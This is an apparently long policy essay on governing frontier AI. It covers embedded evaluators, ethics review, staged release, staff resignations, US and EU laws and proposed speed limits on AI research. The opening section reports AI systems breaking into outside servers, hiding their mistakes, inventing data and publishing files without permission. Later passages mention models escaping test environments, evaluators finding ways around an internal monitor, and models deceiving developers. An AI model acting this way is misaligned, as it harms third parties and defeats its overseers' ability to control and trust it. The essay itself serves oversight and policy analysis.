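The July break-in was one of more than ten incidents at OpenAI. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the Times report, says that the company's systems tried without instructions to break into various organisations, including US government websites. They also hid their own mistakes, invented data and put files on the public internet without permission. An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every concern seriously and has channels for staff to report problems. He accepted that it needed to improve faster, and said it had slowed some of its research. It has also suspended the release of GPT-6.1.

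Other companies have had similar failures. By late September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during evaluations, and Google and Meta had also disclosed escapes from test environments. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, blamed OpenAI's poor security and careless training but thought its rivals were little better.

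The number of incidents is a poor way to rank the companies, because a company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents. The emails are better evidence against self-regulation. OpenAI's executives received a specific warning from people who understood the tests, and they put the release date first. A company's better knowledge of its own systems does not help if the people who have that knowledge can't delay a launch.

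These incidents also showed a gap in how companies use their frameworks. Many safety tests are meant to decide whether a model is ready for release, but the Hugging Face attack happened while OpenAI was still testing. METR had argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, and that testing before release is not enough to manage the risk.

### What outside evaluators can see

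Embedded evaluators could find problems that a test before release would miss. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can watch a model during training, follow decisions about it and talk directly to staff.

Outsiders had already gained more access before this. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read their reasoning. The companies decided which of the non-public evidence it could release. METR's work at Anthropic that autumn took place on several different terms:

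| Subject and date of METR's review | What METR could use | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days with the model | Could review and edit it |
| Risk of misaligned behaviour, October | The company's internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but redacted nothing |
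| Speed of AI research, November | A private risk report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information |

METR (2026) called the September assessment preliminary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) described the October one as relatively lightweight. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), six METR staff now work inside Anthropic, which can't veto their conclusions. Both assessments were arranged before these evaluators arrived.

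The November investigation went much deeper, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators considered most informative from the public report. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate worry in a race. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it had to leave out, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

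Close access has also led to fixes. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for ways around the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI has since started monitoring all such runs for its most capable models. Earlier, in March, a METR employee found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring.

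Sharing a company's secrets with outside evaluators creates some risk, because thieves can target the evaluators too. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys earlier in 2026 and later probed its computers, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Who should set the pace

Karpf thinks embedded evaluators will fail without the force of law. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because they have to, and face heavy fines if they break the rules. He also expects pay to undermine voluntary evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator doing similar work for a fifth of that would eventually apply for one. If the industry paid evaluators as well as its own staff, they would depend on the companies they were judging. He cites the precedent of Arthur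 Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

Karpf also considers it suspicious that Amodei's proposals all suit Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants the government to require of others. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. OpenAI postponed its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu, but was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

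Anthropic partly addresses this by saying that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR did its September assessment without pay, and it raised about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026. It also publicly contradicted Anthropic weeks before the company's share sale, which one would not expect from Arthur Andersen's history. Accenture fits the standard less well because it helps businesses adopt AI, including Claude, and it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluators, and no standard for what they may see or how they should report it.

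Amodei replies more broadly that Anthropic's record justifies its strategy, because the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Outsiders can't easily check how much it gave up, and in the same years it became one of the leading AI companies. OpenAI's blueprint also accepts that companies should not settle the largest questions about frontier AI alone, and leaves them to democratic processes.

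Karpf's objection about authority is harder to answer than his objection about pay. He quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who complains that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. An evaluator who thought a training run was too dangerous could warn the public but could not stop the run, and might lose access afterwards. Amodei's proposed legislation would make embedded evaluators compulsory, so Anthropic could no longer remove them.

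## Self-regulation by researchers, universities and professional bodies

Researchers can refuse to carry out a training run they consider dangerous, and universities, funders, journals and conferences can decline to approve, pay for or publish such work. Supporters of self-regulation think that the people closest to research are best placed to restrain it, because they understand a project better than a legislator would and can change its design before anyone has collected data or trained a model. Biologists regulated themselves this way in 1974, when they halted recombinant DNA experiments. But scientists who judge their colleagues' work usually belong to the same field and want it to prosper.

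### What an ethics board may consider

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) is a committee, usually at a university or hospital, that must approve most research on people before it starts. Federal rules require these boards, but the institutions choose the members. A board checks that researchers have kept the risks to participants as low as they can, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. It can demand changes or refuse approval.

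Institutional review boards don't review most research on large language models. Their rules define a human subject as a living person about whom the researcher obtains data, either by interacting with that person or by using identifiable private information. Someone who trains a model on public web pages is studying an algorithm, and Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, report that boards such as the one at Stanford, their own university, don't count this as research on human subjects.

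Even when a board reviews a project, under the rules it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Suppose researchers want to test how well a chatbot can change volunteers' political views. The board can ask whether the volunteers have consented and whether the researchers will protect their data, but it can't object that a political party might later use the method on millions of voters. The rule is lopsided, because the board may still count the importance of the knowledge in the study's favour. But it also protects researchers, because without it a board could block a study of immigration if members disliked the policies that the results might support.

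*The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, by SACHRP, an advisory committee to the US health department, recommends that review boards also try to reduce risks to living people outside a study. This would be useful for an experiment in which an AI agent might break into strangers' computers, but it would not cover harm from products that someone later built on the results.

The federal rules mainly bind institutions that take federal money, so a company that pays for its own training runs seldom needs a board's approval. Since 2013, Microsoft has run a broader ethics review of its research that considers communities and societies as well as participants. Bernstein and colleagues call this approach "unfortunately rare".

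### Stanford's review of social risks

Bernstein and colleagues set up the Ethics and Society Review at Stanford to examine the risks ethics boards leave out. Applicants for grants from a large AI institute at the university had to describe their project's risks to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world, and explain how its design would reduce them. At least two academics, including one from a related field and one from a different field, read each proposal the institute wanted to fund. The institute released no money until the review was complete, but it kept the final decision.

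In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six of the large projects and from 10 of the 35 small ones, and three of the small ones had to respond more than once. It eventually supported all 41. Three cases show what researchers had to do:

- A team building AI tutors had to explain how it would avoid replacing teachers, and how it would stop the software from neglecting pupils who were likely to drop out. It agreed to design for classrooms with a teacher present and to test the system with diverse groups.
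- A team working on satellite images acknowledged that authoritarian governments might use its models for surveillance, but argued that they already had the means to build their own. The panel pointed out that this was an assumption, but did not require an answer.
- A team developing sensors to measure stress at work agreed to explain their privacy protections in every paper. An employer could still copy the sensors and leave out the protections.

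Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey. According to Bernstein and colleagues, 58% said that the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. These results are encouraging, but the survey had no comparison group, and some researchers had applied for the grants because they liked the idea of the review. A survey of researchers also can't show whether the finished projects did less harm.

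The review worked because academics need grants. Several large public funders also ask applicants about the effects of their research on society, but *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that they tend to ask about public benefit. Applicants therefore have little to gain from volunteering a list of possible harms.

### Impact statements and ethics flags at conferences

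AI researchers build their reputations largely through a few conferences. In 2020 one of the biggest, NeurIPS, began requiring every paper to include a broader impact statement. Authors had to discuss both good and bad outcomes, according to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). They received little guidance, and some were confused about how reviewers would assess the statements.

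That study examined a sample of 300 statements, which covered subjects such as privacy, jobs and the environment. Some authors described specific consequences, while others wrote in general terms. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) then collected all 1,898 statements so that researchers could compare authors by subject, country and type of employer. These studies show what authors were willing to write about finished work, but not whether writing it changed anyone's research. NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021.

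Better evidence comes from ICLR, a conference that publishes all its submissions and reviews. Its reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns, and the number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, followed 446 flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, and compared each with a later version:

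| What changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The 76 teams that changed their research took steps such as adding safety tests, removing people's names from data or restricting access to it. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. In these papers, authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after a rejection.

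The 17% may understate the influence of flags. The study left out flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors had the most reason to satisfy reviewers, and it could not count projects that authors abandoned. Some flags were probably mistaken, since in most of the 25 histories only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. Still, a reviewer who sees a paper after the experiments are over has little chance of changing them. Nishi and colleagues propose an earlier ethics review, like Stanford's, and want authors to disclose previous flags when they resubmit.

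Frontier companies have an easy way round conference rules, because they can announce a model on their own website or keep the research secret.

### Treating language models like dangerous biology

Biologists use the category "dual-use research of concern" for experiments that could do great good or great harm, such as altering a flu virus to learn how pandemics start. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, propose putting research on powerful language models in the same category. Researchers could still do the work, but they would have to test for misuse and publish the results with the model.

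Grinbaum and Adomaitis adapt seven warning signs that an American biosecurity board drew up in 2007. Imagine that a university team wants to train a model to find security flaws in software, have it write working attacks to prove that the flaws are real, and publish the weights. The reviewers might reach these conclusions:

| Warning sign in biology | Version for language models | The sample project |
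|---|---|---|
| Makes an agent more harmful | Makes cyberattacks or disinformation more effective | Yes |
| Defeats immunity | Outpaces defences | Yes, if attacks arrive faster than repairs |
| Resists treatment or detection | Behaves in ways people can't predict or detect | Unknown until testing |
| Spreads more easily | Disguises malicious code or intent | Possibly |
| Infects new hosts | Lets more people carry out attacks | Yes, if anyone can download it |
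| Makes a population more vulnerable | Makes people more dependent on AI | Little effect |
| Creates a new pathogen | Creates new kinds of harm | Yes, if it finds unknown flaws |

Grinbaum and Adomaitis do not work through a particular project, but the policy that American universities followed for biology from 2015 suggests how the review would proceed:

1. The lead researcher reports to a university committee that the project shows one or more of the warning signs.
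2. The committee weighs the risks against the benefits. Here, the owners of the software could repair flaws before criminals found them.
3. The committee and the researcher write a plan to reduce the risk. The team might test the model on an isolated network, tell software owners about flaws before publishing anything, and share the model only with approved security experts.
4. The funder approves the plan and makes it a condition of the grant, and the committee checks each year that the team is following it.

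The adapted warning signs are too broad to separate dangerous projects from ordinary ones. Any popular chatbot makes people more dependent on AI, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that language model research in general qualifies. The 2015 policy avoided this problem by applying only to 15 especially dangerous germs and toxins. An AI version would need a similar list, perhaps of abilities such as writing cyberattacks. Without one, committees would have to review almost everything.

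Grinbaum and Adomaitis admit that the rules for biology had little lasting effect on science, partly because they required researchers to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible". Strict rules could also stop small teams from sharing models that others need in order to check their results. The largest gap is that this kind of review depends on public funding, which the main developers of language models don't need.

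### Releasing a model in stages

Developers can also limit harm by releasing a model gradually. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released larger and larger versions over nine months, ending with the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had published their own copy.

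Staged release gives people time to prepare, but only while the developer controls the model. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models only to researchers it had approved. Someone leaked them within about a week, and nobody could then withdraw them.

OpenAI calls its current approach iterative deployment. It releases a model, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in October 2026, objects that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as models become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). His objection is strongest for irreversible failures, because small failures can teach developers things that no laboratory test would. Iterative deployment also does not prevent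 accidents during testing, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face.

### Codes of ethics and licences to practise

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society for computer scientists, has a code of ethics that goes further than many laws. Under the 2018 version, members should take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning. If they can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess those risks frequently or not deploy the system. Taken literally, this could rule out most frontier models. But the strongest penalty is expulsion from the ACM, and people don't need to be members to work in AI.

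The code may also have little influence on people who do read it. In 2018 Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave 63 students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from software work. Those told to consider the ACM code made much the same choices as those who had not seen it.

Doctors have more to lose, because treating patients without a licence is a crime. In 2010 Britain's General Medical Council barred Andrew Wakefield from practising after finding that he had carried out unethical research on children. A licence can also protect people who refuse to do something dangerous. If the law requires a licensed engineer to approve the design of a bridge, a company can't replace an engineer who refuses with someone who has no licence.

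Licensing in medicine and engineering is less strict for research and commercial products than this comparison suggests. A biologist who never treats patients needs no medical licence, even to work on dangerous viruses. Many American states let engineers design products for a manufacturer without a licence, and AI developers have similar jobs. American licensing boards introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013 but dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

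Licensing the people who lead frontier training runs might be practical, since there are few of them. But a professional body could not impose licensing alone, because only the law can stop a company from hiring unlicensed people. The profession would also have to agree on what counts as safe practice, and AI researchers have no equivalent of the standard calculations engineers use for a bridge.

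### What universities can do about frontier companies

University rules may still affect frontier AI indirectly, because companies use ideas from academic research and, as Scher notes, researchers can develop many new methods with only a few chips. Reviewing this work at universities could delay some advances. But company researchers might discover the same methods, and a university with strict rules could lose staff to companies.

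A company could also copy the Stanford review, but tie it to hiring or computing power, since its researchers don't need grants. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could require a review before a team hires anyone. A frontier developer could also require one before a team gets the chips for a large training run, which would give reviewers influence before the model existed. But the company's executives would choose the reviewers and could overrule them.

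### Refusing and resigning

Researchers can refuse to do dangerous work without waiting for their employer or profession to set up a review. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google did not renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued with other contractors, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

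The resignations of autumn 2026 were about frontier development as a whole. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September after three years of research there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. In a statement that Revkin (2026) reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, he urged other researchers to call for different conditions rather than accept the race. He added that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

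Two senior colleagues publicly supported parts of his statement but stayed at Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the more senior employees were, the more worried they were.

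Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, and was about to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he doubts that there will be political will for restraint while only insiders can see what frontier companies are doing. Robinson, who quit OpenAI, wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where several layers of backup prevent one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security and working more with outside testers, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

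Coxon's departure had more effect on public debate than earlier resignations. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of attention to AI risk, which grew when company leaders called for a slowdown. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks timing made the difference, because the Hugging Face attack and recent AI breakthroughs had already made people outside the industry uneasy. The employees' letter in July also contributed to the calls for a slowdown.

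On 8 October Yoshua Bengio asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier AI companies. Bengio (2026) argues in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that their work is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He acknowledges that insiders have information and resources that the public lacks. He is also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build safer AI, which has more than $200 million in commitments from Canada and Germany. He therefore has an interest in staff leaving, but this also means some who leave could continue their research elsewhere.

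80,000 Hours' careers guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives safety researchers reasons to stay at an AI company, where they can use stronger models and more computing power and help write safety policies. It generally advises against jobs that mainly speed up AI development. It also rejects the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway, since a company usually hires the person it expects to do the job best. By the same reasoning, a good safety researcher has another reason to stay, because the replacement might be worse.

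Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, although he believes that such technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) writes that no private company should be able to impose this kind of risk. He supports the right kind of global prohibition on superintelligence and thinks Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race. *Should I work at a frontier AI lab?* takes the opposite view of safety jobs, arguing that most safety work at these companies "enables or excuses continued scaling". OpenAI executives ignored warnings from two employees before July, which is evidence that insiders may have little influence, but outsiders could not have given those warnings.

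Money makes it harder to judge people's reasons for staying. Carlsmith decided to accept Anthropic shares for the time being, while acknowledging that he could lose a lot of money if the company put safety first. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI used financial incentives until May 2024 to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. The silence of people who left before then is therefore poor evidence that they approved of its conduct.

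If only the most worried researchers resign, the staff who remain will be less cautious on average. A large group could instead stay and refuse to work on a training run until outsiders had reviewed it. The company could not easily replace them all at once, because few people have the necessary skills. But as AI systems take over more of the research, companies will need fewer people, so a refusal will disrupt their work less.

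## Binding rules short of a ban

Laws can constrain frontier developers without forbidding their work. Legislators can require developers to disclose their safety plans, submit to tests, obtain a licence, pay for harm or wait between one model and the next. Staff who refuse dangerous work can restrain a company only while it needs them, and outside evaluators can do so only while it lets them in, but a law depends on neither condition.

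### Who has to prove what

American drug law shows why it matters who bears the burden of proof. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. From 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data, which restarted the 60-day period. Elsewhere the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. In 1962 Congress reversed the default by requiring FDA approval before a new drug could be sold.

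Rules for AI divide the burden in several ways:

| Rule | What the developer must do before its next model | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish a safety plan and test results | A regulator must prove that the developer lied or broke its plan |
| Mandatory testing | Let outsiders test the model | The government must show that the risk is unacceptable |
| Licensing | Get approval | The developer must show that it meets the standard |
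| Liability | Nothing | Injured people must prove, afterwards, that the developer caused the harm, and usually that it was careless |
| Speed limit | Wait, or keep progress below a cap | Nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous |

A licence can apply to training or to release. A regulator deciding whether to allow training has no model to test, so it must judge the company's security, plans and record.

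Liability leaves developers free to choose their own precautions, and works best for harms they can afford to pay for. If a company has a probability *p* of causing damage *D*, it should be willing to spend up to *p* × *D* on prevention. But it can't lose more than its own value *W*, so its real incentive is

*p* × min(*D*, *W*).

A company worth $1 trillion that runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage imposes an expected cost of $100 billion on other people, but its own expected loss is only $10 billion. Lawsuits can't recover more than the company is worth, and nobody could sue after an extinction.

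David Sacks would rely on product liability. Amodei wants it alongside regulation, and Mowshowitz quotes him with approval. Companies would be liable when they failed to take reasonable care, even if they had complied with AI legislation.

### The laws of Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. A model that takes more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer does not need permission to release the model, but the Commission can later require it to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission can also fine the developer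 up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies almost entirely on disclosure. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation but can't block a release. Each company writes its own framework, so a company that promises little can comply easily.

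New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature voted to forbid the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version drops that prohibition and closely follows California's law. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists a third state law, in Illinois, that Anthropic supported.

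Amodei explains there why Anthropic at first asked only for disclosure. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules might have created paperwork and missed the real dangers. Disclosure would provide evidence for writing better rules later. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to publish safety frameworks, but Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding tests.

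President Trump's order of June 2026 provides for testing before release, but developers can legally decline. Outsiders can't tell how strict the tests are, because the government's rulebook is private.

### Early signs of compliance

The first public dispute over SB 53 came in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore the law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk but had not added the safeguards against misalignment that the group believed the framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, but it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. SB 53 had made the company's voluntary commitments legally binding, but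 a prosecutor would still have had to prove what those commitments required.

In Europe, most leading developers signed a code of practice that explains how to comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so their first year under the Act is better evidence of their willingness to cooperate than of what enforcement can achieve.

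Incident reporting has a gap that the summer's break-ins made important. Under the state laws, most kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm such as death, injury or loss of property, though some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls also count. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these laws with a federal draft from June that would not require actual harm but leaves out the deception cases. A model that broke into a stranger's server and did no damage might therefore be reportable under the federal draft but not under the state laws.

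ARI (2026), an advocacy group, and many other organisations wrote to Senate leaders to complain that companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They asked for government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. The signatories are campaigners, but their case has some support, because METR's criticism of Anthropic's August risk report did not oblige the company to slow down.

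### Three bills in Congress

Federal legislators spent much of 2026 arguing about whether a national AI law should preempt (override) state ones. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June, had many of the provisions safety advocates wanted. DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that it could override the three state laws on frontier developers. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought that preemption made it, as written, worse than nothing.

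In July Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, turned the core of the draft into the FRONTIER Act. That version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in how much a developer must do before it can proceed:

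- **FRONTIER** would have independent organisations assess models, but would set no binding federal safety standards. The government would need a reason to intervene.
- **MONITOR** would also use independent assessors, and would forbid the release of an advanced model until the government approved it.
- **SAFE** would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as public release. Models would have to meet federal standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties.

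SAFE is also the only one of the three that directly addresses speed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities, or limit the resources used to develop them. It could also demand meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

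Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt development. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the main rules would begin in September 2028. Anthropic plans to start training its next model in January 2027, so that model and probably several successors would come before those rules took effect.

Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects President Trump to veto any such bill (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Another academic Stanton interviewed thought Republicans might cooperate after seeing the results of inaction.

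A regulator also needs enough skilled staff to use its powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a check before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. It suggests that, because there are only about five frontier labs to assess, the government might do the work faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

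Binding rules may not prevent harm if regulators leave too much of the checking to the companies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

### Amodei's five principles

In June Amodei had proposed a system modelled on the FAA. Outside testers would examine large models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block a model's deployment. His essay of 30 November goes further, because the government could also block training and internal use. Stanton sets out its five principles:

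1. Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model. The government can block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
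4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

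A simple calculation shows what this would do. Suppose that a company would need *R* days to develop its next model with the help of its old one, and that the new model makes the research *k* times faster. Without a rule, the next model takes *R*/*k* days. With a wait of *w* days, the company works at the old speed for *w* days and at the new speed after that, which takes *w* + (*R* − *w*)/*k* days. The delay is the difference:

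*w* × (1 − 1/*k*).

| Length of wait | Delay if the new model speeds up research 1.25 times | Delay if it doubles the speed | Delay if it makes research ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 days | 7 days | 13 days |
| 60 days | 12 days | 30 days | 54 days |
| 90 days | 18 days | 45 days | 81 days |

The wait delays a company only slightly while AI adds little to research, but the delay grows much longer as AI takes over the work. If *R* is 300 days and the new model is ten times faster, the next model takes 30 days without a rule and 111 days with a 90-day wait. However, older models remain available during the wait, so once a model that has finished its own wait can help build a successor in less than 90 days, the rule no longer delays that successor, and the agency would have to lengthen the wait.

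Companies could also weaken the rule by advancing in small steps, none "significantly" greater than the last. Regulators would need to measure each model against the last one that completed a wait, rather than the one immediately before it. They would also have to decide which tasks count as improving future models. Amodei points out that companies have long used AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data.

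Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, shorter than the 60 to 90 days that its CEO, Dario Amodei, recommends. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the gap to pressure from investors to keep up in the race. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen its wait. The gap illustrates his case for legislation, since a company that waits alone falls behind rivals that don't.

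### One model under each set of rules

A hypothetical American company with annual revenue of $2 billion wants to train a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. It plans to use the model for its own AI research for 90 days and then release it in the United States and Europe. During testing, the model finds software flaws better than most professionals. It also gets out of its test environment and into another company's server, where it does no damage.

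| Rules | Training | First 90 days, inside the company | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Goes ahead after notice to the Commission | Goes ahead | Goes ahead once the company has tested the model and reduced the risks |
| California's SB 53 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead, with risk summaries to the state | Goes ahead with a published report |
| June 2026 order | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead, perhaps after voluntary tests |
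| FRONTIER | Goes ahead unless the government intervenes | Goes ahead unless the government intervenes | Goes ahead unless the government blocks it |
| MONITOR | Goes ahead | Probably goes ahead | Stopped until the government approves it |
| SAFE, once in force | May face limits on computing power | Delayed for tests, and perhaps stopped | Stopped if it fails federal standards |
| Amodei's principles | Goes ahead after a risk assessment, unless the government blocks it | No use in frontier research for 60 to 90 days | Delayed for tests, and perhaps stopped |

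The Sanders and Casar bill would stop the project before training began. Under the laws already in force, the company would probably release the model on schedule. If it ignored its duties, California could fine it $1 million per violation, or about four and a half hours of revenue. The maximum European fine, 3% of turnover, would be $60 million, or 11 days of revenue.

The middle column matters most if the danger comes from AI that improves AI. Under MONITOR, the company could use its new model to design the next one while the government was still deciding whether to allow the new model's public release. SAFE and Amodei's principles would close that gap, and SAFE would also let government evaluators learn of the escape without relying on the company's report.

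### Sacks on capture and licensing

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape rules to keep out competitors. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote Sacks's argument that testing and reporting are fixed costs, which large labs can absorb but makers of small custom models can't. If compliance cost $20 million a year, the imagined company would spend 1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend all of its revenue.

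Legislators can address much of this with thresholds. SB 53 applies its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the federal draft from June would have covered only developers above $50 million. Custom models need a separate rule, because a business might adapt one base model in hundreds of ways. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally counts as the developer of a new one only if the change takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. However, removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and customise.

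Some evidence also supports the suspicion of Anthropic. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating privately to legislators. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. Six weeks later Amodei publicly endorsed a government power to block training.

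Some of his principles would hurt Anthropic more than its smaller rivals. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier mainly slows whoever is ahead and gives followers time to catch up. Audits are more likely to protect large companies, because every developer the law covers has to pay for them. Whether a bill amounts to regulatory capture depends more on its thresholds and who writes the standards than on who asked for it.

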